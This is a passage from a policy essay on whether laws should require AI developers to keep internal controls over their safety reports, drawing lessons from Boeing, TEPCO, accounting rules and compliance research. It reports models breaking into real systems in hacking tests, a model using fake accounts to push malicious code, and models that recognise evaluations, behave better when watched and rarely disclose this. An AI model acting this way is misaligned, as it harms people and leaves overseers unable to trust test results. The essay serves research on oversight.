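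According to the NTSB report, Boeing had removal records for 62 occasions since 2018 on which workers opened or removed a door plug during production. Inspectors who examined 169 other aircraft of the same model after the accident found every bolt in place. The control therefore seems to have worked most of the time. But a count based on records omits any other undocumented openings, and the inspections would not have revealed them if workers had put the bolts back.

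A scandal can also turn out to be smaller than first suspected. The Japan Times reported that the regulator's preliminary investigation found no problem with 14 of TEPCO's 29 suspected cases. The regulator attributed those 14 to differences in technical opinion between TEPCO and GE, and found that six others might involve a failure to meet technical requirements.

Warnings are also much easier to recognise afterwards. Boeing employees filed 35 internal reports about the removal instruction between January 2019 and April 2024, some of them after the accident. Without knowing how many reports employees filed about other instructions, it is hard to say whether managers should have singled this one out.

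The opposite error is just as likely, because investigators can study only the failures that came to light. TEPCO's earliest known falsification dates from 1977, but the practice was exposed only 25 years later, through an informant and GE's archive. If GE had also destroyed its copies after a year, TEPCO's controls might still appear to have worked.

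## Whether the evidence carries over to AI safety

Nobody has tested a legal duty to keep internal controls on AI developers. Anyone who argues for one from the record of banks, factories and hospitals relies on five premises:

1. Important reporting errors arise in processes that controls can reach.
2. A legal duty produces working controls and not only paperwork.
3. Working controls make reports more reliable.
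4. They do this for safety information as they do for accounts.
5. The gain exceeds the cost.

Someone who is 80 per cent confident of each of the five premises, and whose doubts about them are independent, should be about 33 per cent confident that all five are true (0.8 to the fifth power). But most of the premises can be partly true. For instance, a mandate that produced working controls at only half of all developers could still do some good.

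### Errors that controls can reach

Many known failures in AI reporting include an error that an ordinary control could have caught, such as a missing answer or a warning that never reached the right team. Anthropic disclosed another such failure in September 2026. It had searched about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests and found three break-ins to real systems. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), that search missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Staff noticed them in August while assembling records for METR, and found a fourth break-in, which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had carried out in January.

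Comparing a list of all test runs with a list of the transcripts searched would have revealed the gap. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The wider search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

Such cases are a biased sample. People usually discover errors by comparing records, so errors that records can expose are bound to be common among the known ones. If everyone at a company shares a mistaken belief about what a model would do, the company's documents will agree with each other, and reconciling them won't reveal the mistake. These shared mistakes may well be more dangerous. METR, for example, was less worried about the miscounted answer in Anthropic's staff survey than about how little the survey could show.

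Some errors that controls could catch are still important. For example, sixty unexplained crashes can determine whether a model passes its developer's threshold. Nobody knows what share of all important errors controls could catch.

### Paper programmes

The best-known criticism of mandates of this kind is the law professor Kimberly Krawiec's *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance* (2003), which examined US laws that treat companies more leniently if they have an "effective" compliance programme. Under federal sentencing guidelines adopted in 1991, such a programme could reduce a convicted company's fine by up to 60 per cent. Krawiec argues that companies can easily imitate the outward signs of a good programme, such as a manual, training and a hotline, and that courts struggle to tell afterwards whether the programme worked. A company can therefore get more lenient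 treatment without changing how it behaves.

Krawiec found only three large studies that systematically tested the kind of programme the guidelines recommend, and none of them found that it deterred lawbreaking. In one, companies with more of the recommended features had more wilful and repeated violations of workplace safety rules. The researchers suspected that the programmes were for show, although some companies may have adopted one because they were already in trouble. In a separate study of ethics codes, the overwhelming majority of the 57 employees interviewed at four Canadian companies said their company's code had not changed their behaviour.

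Krawiec also explains how paper programmes can become the legal standard, drawing on research by Edelman, Uggen and Erlanger into companies' internal procedures for discrimination complaints. From the 1960s to the 1980s, writers in personnel and legal journals told employers that these procedures would protect them in court, although the law then gave little support for this. Employers adopted the procedures anyway, and judges later accepted them because they had become normal practice. After the Supreme Court signalled in 1986 that a good procedure might help an employer, employers raised the defence in 116 cases. Courts indicated in 91 per cent of these cases that a well-designed procedure could protect the employer, and in 36 per cent the employer's procedure did so. Yet the procedures had almost no effect on the number of complaints to outside agencies.

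The same could happen in Illinois, which requires an assessment of "internal controls" without defining them. Developers, law firms and consultants will have to decide what the term means, and a court may later treat their practices as the standard. The good-faith exception to the ban on false statements gives developers another reason to write an impressive manual, because having one makes it easier to argue that a mistake was reasonable.

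In *The Audit Society*, the accounting scholar Michael Power makes a broader version of the argument. He describes how auditing spread from company accounts to medicine, teaching and the environment, beginning in the early 1980s, and calls the results "rituals of verification". When auditors cannot easily judge the work, they check the system for managing it, and organisations learn to produce whatever is easy to check. At an AI company, every test could have a signed protocol without anyone asking whether the tests are any good.

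Maltby, among others, criticises Power's thesis in *There is no such thing as audit society*. Power (2024) responds to such criticisms in *Twenty-five years of the audit society* by pointing to a model in which keeping an audit trail itself shapes how an organisation works. If that is right, engineers who must record every excluded run may exclude fewer of them, even if no auditor ever reads the records. But they may also just get better at writing reasons for the exclusions.

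Krawiec does not claim that controls never work. The article accepts that most managers are probably sincere, and cites research in which senior managers' commitment, company culture and incentives all affected misconduct. Short and Toffel's research on industrial plants adds close supervision to these conditions. The quality of that supervision probably matters too. Silbey and a co-author studied safety practices inside organisations and found that staff could see the regulator as an ally, a threat or an obstacle, depending partly on their expertise and how continuous their relationship with the regulator was. An inspector who knows AI testing and visits regularly may therefore learn more than one who sends a form once a year.

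Much of Krawiec's evidence also concerns codes and training, which rely on people behaving well and leave little for an outsider to verify. By contrast, if a company checks 1,000 scheduled runs against a results file of 940 rows, an inspector can repeat the comparison in minutes. A duty is therefore more likely to produce working controls if somebody outside the company repeats a sample of the checks. Without that outside checking, Krawiec's prediction seems the safer one.

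### Controls that work, and reports that still mislead

Working controls should make reports more reliable, because they catch some errors before publication. The bank study supports this, since loan-loss provisions matched later write-offs more closely after the 1991 law. But people who can no longer mislead in one way may switch to another, as managers apparently did after 2002, when they manipulated accruals less and operating decisions more.

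Suppose staff mishandled the data behind 10 per cent of the claims in a safety report and, independently, 10 per cent of the claims overstate what the test can show. About 19 per cent of the claims would have at least one fault. Controls that remove four-fifths of the data errors would reduce this to about 12 per cent. But if a team that can no longer drop unfavourable runs chooses easier tests instead, and overstated claims rise to 15 per cent, the total would rise to about 17 per cent. The report would still be more reliable than before the controls, but by much less than the fall in data errors suggests.

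As a partial remedy, Brundage and colleagues propose letting auditors set their own measures and criteria for a test, instead of only confirming the ones the company chose, and protecting those criteria against gaming. This would make it harder for a company to pass an audit with an easy test, but it requires auditors who can design better tests.

### What accountants have and AI testers lack

*Sarbanes-Oxley for AI* (2026) makes the most direct case for copying the accounting rules. It argues that AI companies resemble listed companies before the 2002 act, because they know much more than outsiders, have poorly aligned incentives, report on themselves and face no required outside verification. It proposes adapting the act's main parts to AI, including personal certification, independent audits, an oversight body and internal controls. It also proposes rules with no equivalent in finance,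 such as a duty to disclose features that make a chatbot seem human.

An article in Fortune (2026) argues for the FRONTIER Act on similar grounds. It points out that Boeing would not decide alone whether a faulty aircraft is ready to fly, and that drug companies don't have the final say on their own trials. Both examples concern official approval, which is a much stronger power than requiring companies to keep internal controls.

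Both arguments explain well why AI companies might report too favourably. They are less convincing about the remedy, because controls over accounts depend on double-entry bookkeeping, agreed measurement rules, later cash flows and a trained profession, and AI testing largely lacks these.

In double-entry bookkeeping, an accountant records every transaction in two places. A company that buys a server for $10,000 adds that amount to its equipment and subtracts it from its cash. If a clerk forgets one entry, the books don't balance. If the clerk forgets both, the bank statement still shows the payment. In a safety test, however, an engineer can delete 60 runs and every remaining total will still add up. Developers can create a rough equivalent of the second entry by comparing the results with the scheduling system or with a cloud provider's bill for computing time. That would expose missing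 runs, but not wrongly graded ones.

Accounting standards also define how companies measure things, such as when a sale counts as revenue. No comparable standard defines how AI developers should count a crashed run or how many attempts to allow. The rules are least settled for misalignment. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, describes tests for misalignment as "still nascent". Testers have to determine whether a model will misbehave when it gets the chance, which is much harder than determining what it can do. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) says that AI progress has outpaced several practices for managing risk. AISI offers to help the industry develop best practice that could later inform formal standards, but does not seek to impose requirements.

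Until such standards exist, controls can mostly just hold a developer to rules it wrote itself. That is a weakness, but controls may still be useful. Some of the best evidence that controls help comes from loan-loss provisions, which are also estimates that leave a lot to judgement.

The lack of later cash flows is a more serious problem. A bank that underestimates its bad loans eventually has to write them off, which exposes the error, but a developer that underestimates the risk of a catastrophe may never find out. Suppose two developers both report a very low yearly risk, but the true figure is 0.1 per cent for one and 1 per cent for the other. The chance of a year without a catastrophe is then 99.9 per cent for the first and 99 per cent for the second, so such a year gives a regulator almost no information about which report was right.

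Smaller predictions are easier to check. A developer could test how its agents handle login credentials, use the results to predict how often they will misuse credentials in the company's own network, and compare that prediction with what its monitoring finds. A persistent gap would suggest a bad test, bad records or a change in the model. This comparison is the closest thing AI safety has to an accounting write-off, but it fails if the model hides its misuse from the monitoring.

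Accounting also has a profession to carry out its checks. NTIA, an agency of the US Commerce Department, explains that financial audits cover both a company's controls and its figures, and review claims that management has already certified. Auditors share training, licences and a standard form of opinion. AI has only a few experienced assessors, with no common licence or agreed wording for their conclusions.

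Lawmakers may not need to wait for a profession to appear, however. The standard audit opinion took shape only after the crash of 1929, according to *The profession that could fix AI governance hasn't been asked*, an opinion article in Accounting Today. Demand for audits could help create AI auditors too, although the first ones would probably make many mistakes. Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation programme and an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. This body would be modelled on the PCAOB, which accounting did not have until 2002.

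The evidence from finance therefore carries over best to the parts of a safety report that resemble bookkeeping, such as the number of runs, the model version and the date staff learned of an incident. The clinical and nuclear cases support the same use of controls. The evidence has much less bearing on the conclusions developers draw from those records.

### Tests that models recognise

A developer can keep perfect records of a test that shows very little. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (凤凰网, 2026) reports that, before the release of Claude Mythos 5.2, AISI found that the model considered whether it was being evaluated in 96 per cent of the runs in one test. If a model behaves better when it suspects it is being tested, its good behaviour in the test is weak evidence about its behaviour elsewhere. Bad behaviour in the test is still informative, since the model misbehaved even though it may have suspected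 it was being tested.

There is evidence that models not only consider whether they are being tested but also act on that possibility. Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, reports that removing a model's awareness of being tested increased covert harmful behaviour, while adding awareness reduced it. Apollo Research (2026) warns that a model that can deceive and recognise tests could seem harmless to evaluators but behave differently in use.

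Internal controls over reporting do not make a flawed safety test valid, but sound records let other people find the flaw. Suppose a developer notes, for each of 1,000 runs, whether the model suspected a test. The model suspected one in 960 runs and broke the rules in 10 of those. It also broke the rules in four of the other 40. The overall rate is 1.4 per cent, but the rate when the model did not suspect a test is 10 per cent. With only 40 such runs, the true rate could plausibly be from about 3 to 24 per cent, and those scenarios may have differed in other ways too. Still, readers who see the rates separately can tell what to test next, which they could not do from the overall rate alone.

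Outsiders already use published records in this way. In the system card for Mythos 5.2, Anthropic reported that awareness of being tested appeared to shape a real choice in 43 per cent of the transcripts from one automated audit, up from 36 per cent for Opus 5.5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) used the card to show that Anthropic had given readers little or no idea of whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Outsiders could not work out the effect from what Anthropic had published.

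Logs of what a model writes may also fail to show that it has recognised an evaluation. *Evaluation Awareness*, by the AI policy think tank IAPS, cites an AISI test in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80 per cent of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3 per cent of interactions. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. Apollo Research therefore wants outside evaluators to have access to the model's internal workings as well as its output.

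Even experts who study the same model can disagree about what its behaviour means. In one AISI test, Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real developer into approving malicious code. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model tested, but disagreed about why newer models behaved better. Their training may have improved, or they may have detected that they were being tested. An audit trail can't settle which explanation is right, but it would help someone design an experiment that could.

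Internal controls can at least require developers to report the doubt. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* lists as a limitation that models' awareness of being tested may be more common than the company believes. A control could require a similar note beside every favourable result, with the evidence for and against. This would work only if the people writing the note were free to say that a test had little value.

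### What a mandate would cost

For the largest developers, money is the smallest burden. Large listed companies spend a few million dollars a year on their controls over accounts, and spending $5 million on safety controls would take 1 per cent of revenue for a developer at SB 53's threshold of $500 million. People are harder to find. A company that needs 15 of its 100 safety researchers to document and recheck tests loses 15 per cent of its capacity to design better ones. Software and staff with a background in auditing could do much of the routine work, but only someone who understands the test can judge whether a crash matters.

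Stricter controls can also slow down safety work. In August 2026, AISI reported that agents in one of its hacking tests had taken action against real people, and it paused its highest-risk tests. Several AISI teams worked to tighten the agents' internet access, monitor tests as they ran and reconsider the design of the tests. Around the start of October, AISI announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that most testing could resume. The pause was probably right, but it kept AISI from running its most important tests for some weeks.

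Delaying a release is sometimes useful, since a good control should stop a model that should not go out yet, but it is wasteful if staff spend two weeks collecting signatures on a result that nobody doubts. Limiting full checks to the most important figures would reduce the waste.

The fear of lawsuits is harder to deal with. The law can require every developer to keep records, but engineers worried about lawsuits may write less down and discuss problems by telephone. Brundage and colleagues recommend safe harbours for good-faith safety research and auditing, provided that auditors follow established best practice. Lawmakers could similarly protect candid internal reviews while letting courts obtain the underlying logs. If the logs were protected too, victims of a false report might be unable to prove their case.

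Rules can also go out of date. *Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie report by Ziosi and others, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which acting too early may entrench ineffective policies and waiting may expose society to serious risks. A law that named particular tests could be obsolete within a year. Duties to record the model version, number every run and explain exclusions should last much longer, because they do not depend on what the test measures. Even with these duties in place, Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks.

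Internal control requirements would burden small developers most in proportion to their size. *Towards an AI Accountability Policy* (2023) warns that overregulation, such as mandatory licences to develop AI, would mainly keep out smaller independent developers, including academics and open-source programmers. Requiring internal controls is much less burdensome than requiring a licence, and current state laws reserve their heaviest duties for large companies. The concern about small developers becomes stronger if lawmakers lower the thresholds for those duties, as AB 1 would in California.

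Whether the gain exceeds these costs depends mostly on how large a harm better reports could prevent. Suppose a mandate costs ten developers $10 million each per year, or $100 million in total. If it is meant to prevent a disaster that would cost $1 billion, it would have to reduce the yearly chance of that disaster by 10 percentage points to pay for itself, which is implausible. If the disaster would cost $100 billion, reducing the chance by 0.1 percentage points would be enough. Neither disaster estimate includes the loss of lives. But a more accurate report reduces the risk only if somebody acts on it, by delaying a release, adding a safeguard or enforcing the law.

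### How to measure the effect

Lawmakers could learn much more about a mandate's effect by introducing it in stages. All developers would first have to log and archive their safety tests for six months. A lottery would then choose half of them to adopt the other controls immediately, while the rest could wait a year. An independent team would recalculate a random sample of both groups' published figures from the logs, without knowing which group each figure came from. If errors fell more in the first group than in the second, the mandate would be the likely reason.

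The small number of frontier developers makes the new controls hard to test. If six companies take part, there are only 20 ways to choose the three that get the controls. Even if those three improved the most, luck alone would produce that result one time in 20. With 12 companies, there are 924 ways to choose six, which gives a much better test, but only if 12 comparable developers exist.

Researchers can get around this by randomly assigning tests instead of companies. Each developer would register every planned test, and a lottery would assign half to the full set of controls and half to the developer's usual procedure. If the controls reduced the share of wrong results from 10 per cent to 5 per cent, the study would need about 430 tests in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Twelve developers would each need to contribute about 72 tests across both groups.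 The lottery would have to leave out tests that decide a release, because those should always get the full controls.

This design could make the controls look less useful than they are, because engineers who learn to number their runs for one test may do so for all of them. It also measures only what the controls achieve when a developer applies them, so it doesn't test whether a law would make developers apply them properly.

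Random inspection comes closer to testing the law. An inspector could draw 300 figures a year at random from all published safety reports and ask for the records behind each one. If 15 were wrong, the estimated error rate would be 5 per cent, with a margin of roughly 2.5 percentage points. No such estimate exists today. The regulator could also randomly choose each quarter which developers to tell that it will check one figure in ten and which to tell that it will check half. If developers make fewer errors in quarters when they expect more checks, the threat of inspection is changing how they work.

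Whatever the design, researchers should not count published corrections, because a developer with better controls will probably publish more of them at first. They should record the hours staff spend on the controls and any delays to releases. A panel of specialists should also judge, without knowing which controls applied, whether each test could support the claim the developer based on it. Otherwise a developer that switched to easier tests would look like a success.

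The laws now in force are unlikely to provide this evidence by themselves. Illinois will require audits from 2028 while California and New York do not, but the same large developers operate in all three states, so there is no separate comparison group. Ziosi et al.'s Carnegie report describes California's SB 53 as a way to generate evidence for later policy. But without a duty to keep test logs, nobody may be able to tell how often published figures were wrong before a mandate began.
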